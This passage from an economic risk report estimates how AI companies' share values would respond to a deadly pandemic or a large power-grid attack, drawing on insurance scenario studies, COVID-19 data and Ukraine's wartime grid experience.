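COVID-19 killed about as many people as this fictional influenza, so it provides a rough test of the model. The model predicted output fairly well but was much less accurate on share prices. The scenario's deepest fall in world output ranges from 2.5% to 7.9%, and the actual fall in 2020 was about 3%. American shares in the scenario lose only 4% to 7% at first but are 28% to 62% below their expected path by the third year. In 2020, American shares actually lost 34% within five weeks and recovered within months. Ruffle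 and colleagues correctly expected online retailers to gain. They also expected oil and gas companies to gain, but energy shares were among the worst performers in the crash.

#### Lloyd's

After COVID-19, Lloyd's of London and the same Cambridge center published a newer scenario, *Human pandemic*, with three levels of severity. At the worst level, more than 5% of infected people die and researchers struggle to develop a vaccine. Lloyd's (2024) estimates the loss in that case at $41.7 trillion over five years, or 6.4% of world output in that period. The headline figure of $13.6 trillion is the average loss across all three levels, weighted by their probability.

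A loss of 6.4% over five years equals roughly 32% of one year's output. This is less than the 40% in the worst version of the 2014 scenario, although the disease's fatality rate among infected people is more than 15 times as high. The results seem to depend more on assumptions about vaccines, government policy and the length of the recession than on the number of deaths.

#### Essential services in the models

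None of these models properly includes the failure of essential services. The 2014 scenario's narrative describes power cuts, empty supermarkets and soldiers delivering supplies, but the inputs to its economic model do not include power cuts. In McKibbin and Sidorenko's model, electricity and food cost more to produce, but companies can still buy them. Lloyd's mentions absence in critical industries, but its list of the sectors most at risk covers travel, retail, food, investment and healthcare. All three estimates therefore assume that essential services keep running, and losses could be far larger if those services stopped.

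### How much absence would stop essential services

Nobody knows what level of absence would cause a breakdown. Gopal and colleagues argue that society will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work, but they do not give a threshold. Ruffle and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for businesses in general. Most can cope while less than 10% of their staff are absent. Above 10%, productivity falls faster than the number of workers, and at 20% many vital operations become difficult and some businesses close.

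In the scenario, absence in an average British workforce stays above 10% for 33 days and above 20% for 15 days. COVID-19 caused much less absence in the United States, where roughly 9 million people, about 6% of the workforce, were off work when infections peaked in January 2022 because they had the disease or were caring for someone who did. The scenario assumes a single large wave and also counts people who stay at home out of fear or because public transport has stopped.

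#### Why averages can mislead

Ruffle and colleagues expect illness to be spread unevenly, with about one organization in eight having twice the national infection rate and one in 50 having three times the rate. If average absence were 10%, some power companies and water utilities could have 20% or 30% of their staff absent.

A small team of specialists can also fail at a much lower infection rate than a large workforce. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single infection in a grid control room can put the whole shift in quarantine. Without good planning, a power company could run out of operators within weeks.

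Suppose a control room has five crews of six people and needs three crews to cover every hour of the day. One infection sends a whole crew home for two weeks. If each operator has a 2% chance of catching the disease in that time, there is a 1.2% chance that too few crews remain. If each has a 6% chance, that rises to 18%. Tripling the infection rate makes a failure about 14 times as likely, even though 94% of the operators are still healthy.

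In 2020, New York's grid operator had more than 30 control-room and support staff live at its two control centers, away from their families, so that they would not bring the virus to work. Isolating a few dozen people this way is practical, but it would be much harder to isolate all the technicians who repair power lines across a state. Nuclear power stations also refuel every 18 to 24 months, which requires hundreds of specialists to work close together.

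#### Staffing data centers

In March 2020, US government guidance listed data center staff among essential workers, which helped them keep going to work during lockdowns. Some companies also limited who could enter their buildings. Equinix, which rents out data center space, closed its sites in several European countries to visitors, including customers' engineers.

Mulhall and colleagues report that most data centers had trouble keeping enough operators and technicians before and during the pandemic. They cite a survey in which human error contributed to more than 70% of outages. Tired or overstretched staff make more errors. A data center needs few people for its size, so it could probably run for some time with a small crew living on site. But an AI data center would gradually lose capacity because its chips and cables need frequent repairs.

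#### Evidence from other services

The next table combines the findings of Mulhall and colleagues with the record of chip production during COVID-19.

| Service | Workers who are hard to replace | What happened in 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Control-room operators, technicians | Supply continued, with strict staffing rules |
| Water | Operators, technicians, drivers | A third of US utilities had staff shortages that affected operations |
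| Food | Meat-plant workers, truck drivers | US meat processing fell by 40% at its lowest point |
| Chips | Process engineers, machine specialists | Most factories kept running, but closures interrupted packaging in Malaysia |

These services were strained but kept running. That is good evidence that they can survive a pandemic like COVID-19, but weak evidence about one that kills many young workers, because people would be much more afraid.

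Some services would also fail later than others. Gopal and colleagues separate the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement from those who repair the equipment and make the spare parts. Society can manage without repairs and new parts for weeks or months, but not indefinitely. A power company could therefore get through the worst wave of infections and then fail because it had no replacement transformers.

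Chip production depends on an especially long list of suppliers. If a factory relies on 100 irreplaceable suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of closing, there is a 63% chance that at least one closes. Stocks of materials can cover a short closure. But in their worst scenario, Gopal and colleagues expect almost all international trade to stop, which would end advanced chip production even if every factory in Taiwan still had enough staff.

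#### Refusal to work

Illness usually keeps workers home for a week or two at different times, but fear can keep most of them home at once. Gopal and colleagues think fear alone could cause a collapse, even if the real risk of infection was low, because workers would hear stories of people whose families died after they brought the disease home.

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice harvest fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear, since far fewer people caught Ebola than would catch pandemic influenza. Making staff live on site can also backfire. In October 2022, after a Covid-19 outbreak at a large iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, China, many workers living under strict isolation rules left on foot, and Apple warned of lower shipments.

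Good protective equipment would make people more willing to work. Mulhall and colleagues simulated the first three months of an extreme pandemic in the United States. They estimated that 27 million vital workers would need about 33 million high-quality respirators, but that only 7.1 million would be available quickly. Even their highest estimate of supply, 12 million, is below their lowest estimate of demand, 16 million. The national stockpile would probably be large enough to protect the people who make and deliver more respirators, so the shortage should ease over time.

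An absence rate of 10% to 20% for several weeks would put essential services under serious strain but would probably not stop most of them. Services are more likely to break down because they lose a few key teams, or because workers refuse to work en masse, than because average absence reaches a particular level. Governments and companies can help services withstand more absence by training substitutes, preparing on-site housing and storing equipment.

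### AI shares at three levels of severity

The table compares a pandemic like COVID-19 with a much deadlier one, and shows how the outcome changes if essential services fail.

| | COVID-like | Severe, services intact | Services failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | About 20 million | 80 to 160 million | At least as many, including deaths from hunger and lack of clean water |
| Ages most affected | Mainly older people | Many people of working age | Many people of working age |
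| Duration | Two to three years, in waves | 12 to 18 months | Months of breakdown, then years of recovery |
| Peak absence | Up to about 6% | 10% to 20% for weeks | Well above 20%, or mass refusal to work |
| Demand for AI | Rises | Rises among customers who can pay | Collapses |
| Customers' finances | Public aid saves most | Many fail, even with aid | Payments stop |
| AI companies' operations | Almost normal | Services run, but few new chips arrive | Data centers shut down as fuel and staff run out |
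| Discount rate | Jumps, then falls | Probably stays high for a year or more | Extremely high, if markets open at all |
| AI share prices | Crash, then probably gain | Crash, then probably stay lower | Lose most or all of their value |

A COVID-like pandemic is the easiest case to judge because there is a record of how technology shares performed in one. AI companies would probably benefit more than software companies did in 2020, provided governments again funded large aid programs and share prices were not already too high.

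#### The best case for gains in a severe pandemic

If the ultra scenario is right, the United States would lose 5.5% of its output for a year and then recover quickly, while foreign money flowed in and interest rates fell. AI companies could keep operating. At the scenario's US death rate of 0.7%, about 37 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would die, and most of the others could work from home. Anthropic's cash would last about 31 months even if its revenue halved permanently.

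Demand for AI would come from several sources. Offices would close again, and employers would want software to do the work of sick employees. Governments and drug companies would spend heavily on the search for treatments and vaccines. If the supply of new chips slowed, companies that already had plenty could charge more for access to them.

Some of these gains are smaller than they sound. The United States has about 170 million workers, who earn $80,000 a year on average. If 1% of them died and AI took over a third of their work at a fifth of the pay, AI companies would together gain about $9 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Drug discovery is also a small market. Gopal and colleagues estimate that the United States has fewer than 200,000 biomedical scientists. If each used $20,000 worth of AI a year, AI companies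 would earn at most $4 billion a year from them. A successful drug could be worth far more, but most of the profit would go to the company that sold it.

The largest gain would come if employers permanently relied more on AI, which they might do after losing a fifth of their staff for weeks. The next table applies the valuation formula to an AI company with revenue of 10C, costs of 9C and growth of 5%. In this example, the company's costs rise by half of any extra revenue, and it cannot cut them if revenue falls.

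| Lasting change in revenue | Discount rate falls to 7% | Stays at 8% | Rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | +125% | +50% | −10% |
| None | +50% | 0% | −40% |
| −3.3% | 0% | −33% | −60% |

If AI firms' revenue rose permanently by 10% and interest rates fell as McKibbin and Sidorenko expect, AI staff's shares could make them much richer during one of the worst disasters in modern history, and would then give them no financial reason to prevent it.

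#### The best case against gains

The same table shows that a rise in the discount rate from 8% to 9.5% would cancel out the gain from a permanent 10% rise in revenue. Investors would have good reason to demand a higher return, because they would not know whether a vaccine was coming or whether services would keep running through the next wave. If the pandemic was deliberate, they would also fear another attack.

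Interest rates might not fall, either. In the 2014 scenario, yields on ten-year US government bonds rise by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points in the first year, before falling below their expected path. McKibbin and Sidorenko find the opposite for the start of a pandemic, so the models are no firm guide to interest rates, the number that matters most for AI shares. A shortage of workers also tends to raise prices, which would make it harder for central banks to cut rates.

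Governments would have less room to help than in 2020, because long-term borrowing costs the US government more than twice as much as it did just before COVID-19. Without aid on the same scale, many of AI companies' customers would go bankrupt or cut their spending. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut theirs at short notice. In the example, a lasting 10% fall in revenue would eliminate the company's free cash flow unless it could reduce its costs.

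The supply of new chips would also shrink, delaying the growth that investors had paid for. Taiwan's output falls by 13.8% in the ultra scenario, about two and a half times the fall in the United States. During an emergency, governments might also cap AI prices or take computing capacity for medical research.

The case against gains is somewhat stronger for the first year or two. A shock that killed 100 million people would almost certainly cause a crash, and a higher discount rate would keep prices down even if nothing else went wrong. AI shares would probably still do better than the average share. Staff who could wait several years to sell might recover their losses or even profit, while those who had to sell early, or who lost their jobs before their share grants vested, would probably be much poorer.

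#### If essential services fail

An AI company cannot benefit from higher demand if its customers have no electricity. Most data centers would also run out of stored fuel within days if deliveries stopped. Mulhall and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who lose water and power at home catch the disease more easily, which leaves fewer workers to restore the supply.

Shareholders' losses would depend on how long the breakdown lasted. An AI company that earned nothing for three months, kept paying all its costs and then got every customer back would lose only about 7% of its value under the formula. A longer breakdown would destroy many of those customers. Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that yields of major crops would drop by 15% to 37% in the year after the loss of industrial agriculture, not counting the effect of missing workers. Gopal and colleagues warn that losing industrial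 fertilizer alone could starve 3 billion people. Stock exchanges, banks and courts might not survive such a disaster well enough for shares to have any value.

In a far deadlier pandemic, AI developers would lose their fortunes, but they would also be in danger. Being unable to get food or clean water for their families would matter far more to them than the price of their shares, so the financial loss adds little to their existing reasons for preventing the disaster.

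Services could also fail in some countries and survive in others. In McKibbin and Sidorenko's model, poorer countries suffer much more than the United States. A breakdown limited to those countries would leave American AI companies with most of their revenue. A breakdown in Taiwan would hurt AI shares out of proportion to the island's small population, because it would stop the supply of advanced chips even if American power stations and data centers kept running.

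## Scenario studies of a sustained attack on the power grid

A sustained attack on the power grid would leave large regions without reliable power for weeks or months. An attacker could cut the power directly while everyone at an AI company was healthy and able to work, whereas in a deadly pandemic power companies might fail gradually as their staff fell ill or stayed at home. Shareholders' losses from an attack would depend mainly on how large an area lost power, how many of the company's customers were in it and how long repairs took.

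### Grid attacks on record

Cyberattacks have so far caused only small, short blackouts. In December 2015, hackers cut power to up to 225,000 customers in three parts of Ukraine for several hours. A customer is usually one household or business, so the attack probably affected more than half a million people. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC, 2016) still rated the effect on the country's power system as low. A second attack a year later cut Kyiv's electricity use by about a fifth for roughly an hour.

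Physical attacks have done more lasting damage. In 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. An attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without power, some for four days.

#### Ukraine since 2022

Russia began large missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. According to Ukraine's central bank, many companies bought generators but had to work at lower capacity, and others could not adapt at all. Output in the last quarter of 2022 was 31.4% lower than a year earlier, compared with 30.6% in the third quarter. The attacks reduced output by more than this difference suggests, because the economy had been recovering before they began.

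Technology firms coped much better. Ukraine's IT exports rose 5.8% to a record $7.3 billion in 2022, according to UkraineInvest's *Record IT exports in 2022 brought the Ukrainian economy $7.3 billion*. The industry group Lviv IT Cluster (2023) reported that no other export sector grew that year. In Ukrinform's *Konstantin Vasyuk, Executive Director of IT Ukraine Association*, Vasyuk says IT companies first moved staff to safer cities, then bought generators and Starlink satellite internet terminals.

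These firms' customers were mostly abroad and still had power, an advantage that an American AI company might lack in a blackout at home. The growth was also weak for the industry, whose IT exports had risen by more than a third in 2021. Exports fell by about 8% in 2023.

Telecoms companies are a harder test because they sell mainly to Ukrainians. Shakhova (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Kyivstar raises outlook as digital business surges despite ongoing war* that recent attacks directly hit sites belonging to Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, but did not interrupt its service. Kyivstar's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 17.5% higher than a year earlier, but its operating profit rose by only 10.3%. At its rival Vodafone Ukraine, revenue rose by 12% over nine months while the profit margin fell by 2.9 percentage points, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Ukraine revenues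 up 12% in year to date*. The cost of backup power may explain part of the lower margins, though Kyivstar was also expanding into less profitable businesses such as ride-hailing.

The attacks have since become heavier. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) describes strikes on ten regions on November 3, 2026, after the hardest winter of the war. Russia has struck the energy system more than 1,000 times since September, according to *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (ABC News, 2026). Repairs around Kyiv take about four days, and new strikes keep adding damage, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026).

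Ukraine's electricity shortage has cost its economy little. *Ukraine to lose 0.4% of GDP in 2026 due to Russian strikes* (Volokita, 2026) reports that the country lacked 7% of the electricity it needed in the last quarter of 2025, and that the central bank expected a 6% shortage in 2026. The bank estimated that the economy would grow by 1.8% that year instead of 2.2%. Kyiv Post reports that the bank later cut its forecast to 1.3%, partly because of the war in the Middle East. The National Bank of Ukraine (2026) found that the shortage hurt manufacturing in January and February.

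Grid operators limit the damage from a power shortage by publishing a schedule of cuts, so factories and offices can plan around them. An AI company could cope with scheduled cuts for a long time, but a sudden and complete blackout would be much harder to manage.

### Official warnings about AI-assisted attacks

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used AI against several kinds of critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's warning is mainly about breaking into computer systems and stealing data, so it is only weak evidence that a large blackout is near.

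*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Energy Department, as saying that expanding the grid for AI gives adversaries more to attack. As of March 2026, the United States had never had a large-scale breach of its grid. In August it declared a national emergency over cyber threats to battery storage and other power equipment, according to *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as 'billion-dollar-blackouts' loom* (Batteries International, 2026). The same article reports a forecast by the security firm Centrii of a 92% chance of a major attack on battery storage within five years. Security firms benefit from such fears, and there is no record of similar attacks to support so precise a number.

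### The "Business Blackout" study

*Business Blackout* (2015), which Lloyd's of London produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is the best-known estimate of what a large grid attack would cost. In its fictional scenario, a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 northeastern states and Washington, DC, an area that produces 32% of American economic output. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

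Phones and the internet fail soon after the power does. Mobile networks run for several hours, then shut down as batteries empty and generators run out of fuel. Card payments stop working, and few cash machines have power. Ports close, and water supplies run short because the pumps have stopped.

The study has three versions, which differ mainly in how long repairs take. Direct losses are the sales businesses lose and the costs households bear because they have no electricity. The total is the output the whole US economy loses over five years.

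| Time until 90% of the area has power | Average time without power | Direct losses | Total loss | Insurance payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21 billion |
| 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71 billion |

Doubling the time to restore power from two weeks to four makes the total loss more than four times as large, mostly because the average person is without power 3.7 times as long. That average more than doubles because repairs in the four-week scenario are slower from the first day. Direct losses rise in exact proportion to the average time without power, at about $16 billion per day.

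To estimate the wider damage, the researchers assumed that people in areas without power would consume and produce half as much as usual. In the mildest version, the affected area has 29.5% of the US population and is dark for an average of 3.78 days in a 91-day quarter. The loss of consumption in that quarter is therefore

0.295 × (3.78 / 91) × 0.5 = 0.61%.

They entered this figure into a model of the US economy, together with a halt to the region's exports and a fall in confidence. The total loss came to about $64 billion for each average day without power in the mildest version and $74 billion in the worst. Lloyd's attributes the increase to effects that build up over time, such as businesses moving elsewhere and foreign investors staying away. Some of the increase comes from the researchers' assumption that confidence would fall by 5% in the mildest version and 20% in the worst.

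The United States could absorb the loss even in the worst version of the scenario. That loss, a trillion dollars, was about 6% of American output in 2015, and the economy returns to its expected path before the end of the third year. Insurers would pay less than a tenth of the total, so businesses and households would bear most of it.

Information and communications companies suffer only 3% of the direct losses in the study, compared with 24% for shops and wholesalers. The 3% figure predates the AI boom and is of little use for estimating the exposure of today's AI companies, whose customers include firms in nearly all the other industries.

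### Later estimates

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. The report finds that the main difficulty is organizing attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets at once, rather than any single technical obstacle that AI could remove. Leading states may already be able to do this, but they have reason to fear retaliation.

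GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage much easier to carry out. At the same cost per person, such an attack would leave about 10 million people without power for a week. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examines even smaller attacks, including one that leaves about 1 million customers without power. An AI company is therefore much more likely to face a regional blackout than a national one.

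Solar storms can also damage power equipment over a large area, so studies of them help test the cost estimates. Using a model described in Eos, Oughton and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-century storm would cut power to 3.5 million Americans and cost $1.22 billion a day. The next table converts the estimates to a common measure, without adjusting for inflation.

| Estimate | People without power | Average time | Loss | Loss per person per day |
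|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 100 million | 7 days | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's, direct losses | 93 million | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $173 |
| Solar storm model | 3.5 million | 1 day | $1.22 billion | $349 |
| Lloyd's, total over five years | 93 million | 3.8 days | $243 billion | $691 |

The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest. GovAI's estimate is close to Lloyd's estimate of direct losses, but Lloyd's total also includes years of slower growth. The total is more relevant to shareholders because an AI company's value depends mostly on its earnings in future years.

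Solar storm estimates vary even more. A later scenario from Lloyd's and the Cambridge center puts worldwide losses at $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion over five years, according to Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. The American blackout in Oughton and colleagues' model, at $1.22 billion a day, would have to last almost three years to reach even the low end of that range. The Lloyd's scenario covers many more countries, but the gap is too wide to rely firmly on either estimate.

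### How long transformers take to replace

Recovery could take longest if an attack destroyed large transformers, which can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Manufacturers build most of them to order, and one can weigh more than 200 tonnes. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Data center construction has lengthened these waits.

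Utilities can restore power before a replacement transformer arrives, even if the wait is two years. They keep some spares, lend them to one another and send power through undamaged lines, as they did after the Metcalf attack. In *Business Blackout*, the damaged generators are out of service for an average of 3.5 to 5.5 months, but 90% of the region has power within a month because other power stations make up the difference.

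The number of spare transformers matters most. Suppose utilities in a region can find 20 suitable spares. If an attack destroys 15 transformers, crews can replace them all within weeks or a few months, depending on transport. If it destroys 40, the last 20 replacements have to come from factories. For two years or more, the region might then have some power every day but not enough for everyone, much like Ukraine. Investors would probably lower their forecasts for new data centers at once, since data centers need the same transformers.

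### What AI companies would lose

#### One region

A blackout in the northeastern United States would not endanger most Anthropic and OpenAI staff, who are in San Francisco. The companies could move work to data centers in other regions if those sites had spare chips and the right software. Ukraine's largest bank, PrivatBank, moved its systems to Amazon's data centers abroad within about 45 days of the 2022 invasion. An AI company that already runs its models in several regions could redirect customers within minutes.

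AI developers also have a reserve of chips that most cloud customers lack. They use many of their chips for training and research, and can interrupt this work to serve paying customers. Some training sites have poor network connections or equipment unsuited to serving customers, so part of the reserve may be unusable.

#### Several regions

A blackout across several regions would remove much of the spare data center capacity, and cloud customers would compete for what remained at the same few sites. Diesel deliveries would fall far short of what the data centers needed, and many customers would be unable to connect, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

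The next table compares how two blackouts would affect an imaginary AI company. The company normally uses 60% of its computing capacity to serve customers and 40% for training. Any surviving chip can do either job, and customers without power buy nothing. The company's yearly revenue is ten times its free cash flow, as in the earlier examples, and all its costs continue.

| | One region | Several regions |
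|---|---|---|
| Length of blackout | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Company's capacity without power | 25% | 80% |
| Normal revenue from customers without power | 15% | 50% |
| Capacity still running | 75% | 20% |
| Capacity that remaining customers need | 51% | 30% |
| Revenue during blackout, compared with normal | 85% | 33% |
| Total revenue lost | 3 days' worth | 37 days' worth |
| Fall in company's value from lost revenue alone | 0.3% | 3% |

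In the regional blackout, the company cuts the share of its capacity used for training from 40% to 24% so that it can serve every customer who still has power. This delays its research by a little over a week. All of its lost revenue comes from customers without power, so extra generators at its own data centers would not have helped. In the larger blackout, the company stops all training and can serve only two thirds of its remaining customers.

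Neither loss of revenue would threaten a company with plenty of cash. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate, 37 days of revenue is about $6.9 billion, or 5% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. Its compute bills might also fall while suppliers could not provide the compute.

Shareholders face the greater danger after the power returns. If the regional attack made investors raise the discount rate from 8% to 8.5%, the company would lose about 14% of its value, far more than it would lose from the blackout itself. The larger blackout could bankrupt many customers and start a deep recession. If it permanently cut the company's free cash flow by a third and raised the discount rate to 10%, as in the earlier slump, the company would lose about 63% of its value in all.

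Insiders might also be unable to sell their shares. The computers that run the Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange are in New Jersey, inside the region that loses power in *Business Blackout*. The exchanges have backup power, but they closed for two days during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and for four trading days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A closure would keep staff from raising money by selling shares during an emergency, though it would not itself destroy the shares' value.

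### Who gets power in a shortage

After a serious attack, a region might have some electricity but not enough for everyone, and grid operators would have to choose whom to cut off. ABC News reports that Ukraine uses scheduled cuts to save power for essential facilities. In the United States, the rules for data centers are changing.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that use at least 75 MW, which includes most large AI sites. Those that connect after 2025 must generally have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. The grid operator can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them, or to reduce their demand, before it cuts off homes. The law exempts some essential users, such as facilities that supply gas to power stations. In January 2026 the board of PJM, the eastern grid operator, proposed cutting power earlier to new data centers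 that do not bring their own.

The rules for allocating power cuts can matter more to an AI company than the size of the shortage. Suppose that data centers use 7% of a region's electricity and that an attack leaves supply 7% short, as in Ukraine at the end of 2025. If the grid operator shares the cuts equally, each data center loses power for an average of about 100 minutes a day. A 1,000 MW campus with full backup generation would then need about 15 truckloads of diesel a day, which a supplier might manage. If the operator cuts off data centers first, they lose all their grid power, which covers the whole shortage. The same campus would then need 210 truckloads a day and would probably shut down.

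The case for cutting power to data centers first is strong when they are used for AI training. A 1,000 MW campus uses as much electricity as about 800,000 average American homes, and its owner can pause training without endangering anyone. Large campuses also tend to have their own connection to the transmission grid, so a grid operator can switch one off without affecting its neighbors, whereas homes often share a circuit with a clinic or a water pump.

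Other data centers run hospital records, payments and emergency services, and utilities themselves depend on cloud software. Cutting their power could slow the recovery. Britain recognized this in September 2024 when it classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The label brings government help during emergencies but does not guarantee electricity.

A sensible rule would protect essential services and pause training, but it would be hard to apply because one building may host a hospital's records, a chatbot and a training run. Grid operators see only the building's total power use, so its owner would have to tell them in advance how far it could reduce demand without stopping essential work. AI companies could argue that their models had become essential too, especially if hospitals and utilities relied on them. But voters have already turned against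 new data centers, and few politicians would want to supply power to a chatbot while homes had no heat.

### Demand for AI cyber defense

A grid attack could also bring AI companies new business, because a large blackout would give governments and companies a powerful reason to adopt AI cyber defenses quickly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American cyber defenses by finding weaknesses and responding to attacks at machine speed, but only if governments and companies quickly put the tools into wide use.

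Investors already think AI developers can win business from security companies. Shares in those companies fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic launched a security product, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), although analysts expected the fall to be temporary.

Higher security spending after an attack could add materially to an AI developer's revenue. The research firm Gartner forecast global spending on information security of about $240 billion in 2026. If an attack permanently raised this by 20%, or $48 billion a year, and AI developers received a quarter of the increase and Anthropic a third of their share, Anthropic would gain $4 billion a year. That is about 6% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For the company in the earlier examples, a lasting 6% rise in revenue, with half of it going to extra costs, would raise the share price by 30%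 if the discount rate stayed at 8%, but a rise in the rate to 9% would cancel the whole gain.

These assumptions are generous. Companies were already buying more protection because of the attacks in autumn 2026, so AI developers would have received some of this money without a blackout. Customers might also prefer a rival's product if the attackers had used Anthropic's model.

AI companies' shareholders could still gain overall after a short regional blackout, since most customers would have power and money to spend, and investors might soon stop worrying. After a long blackout across several regions, utilities and governments would want better defenses just as urgently, but AI companies would have fewer working data centers to provide them, and most of their other customers would be cutting back.
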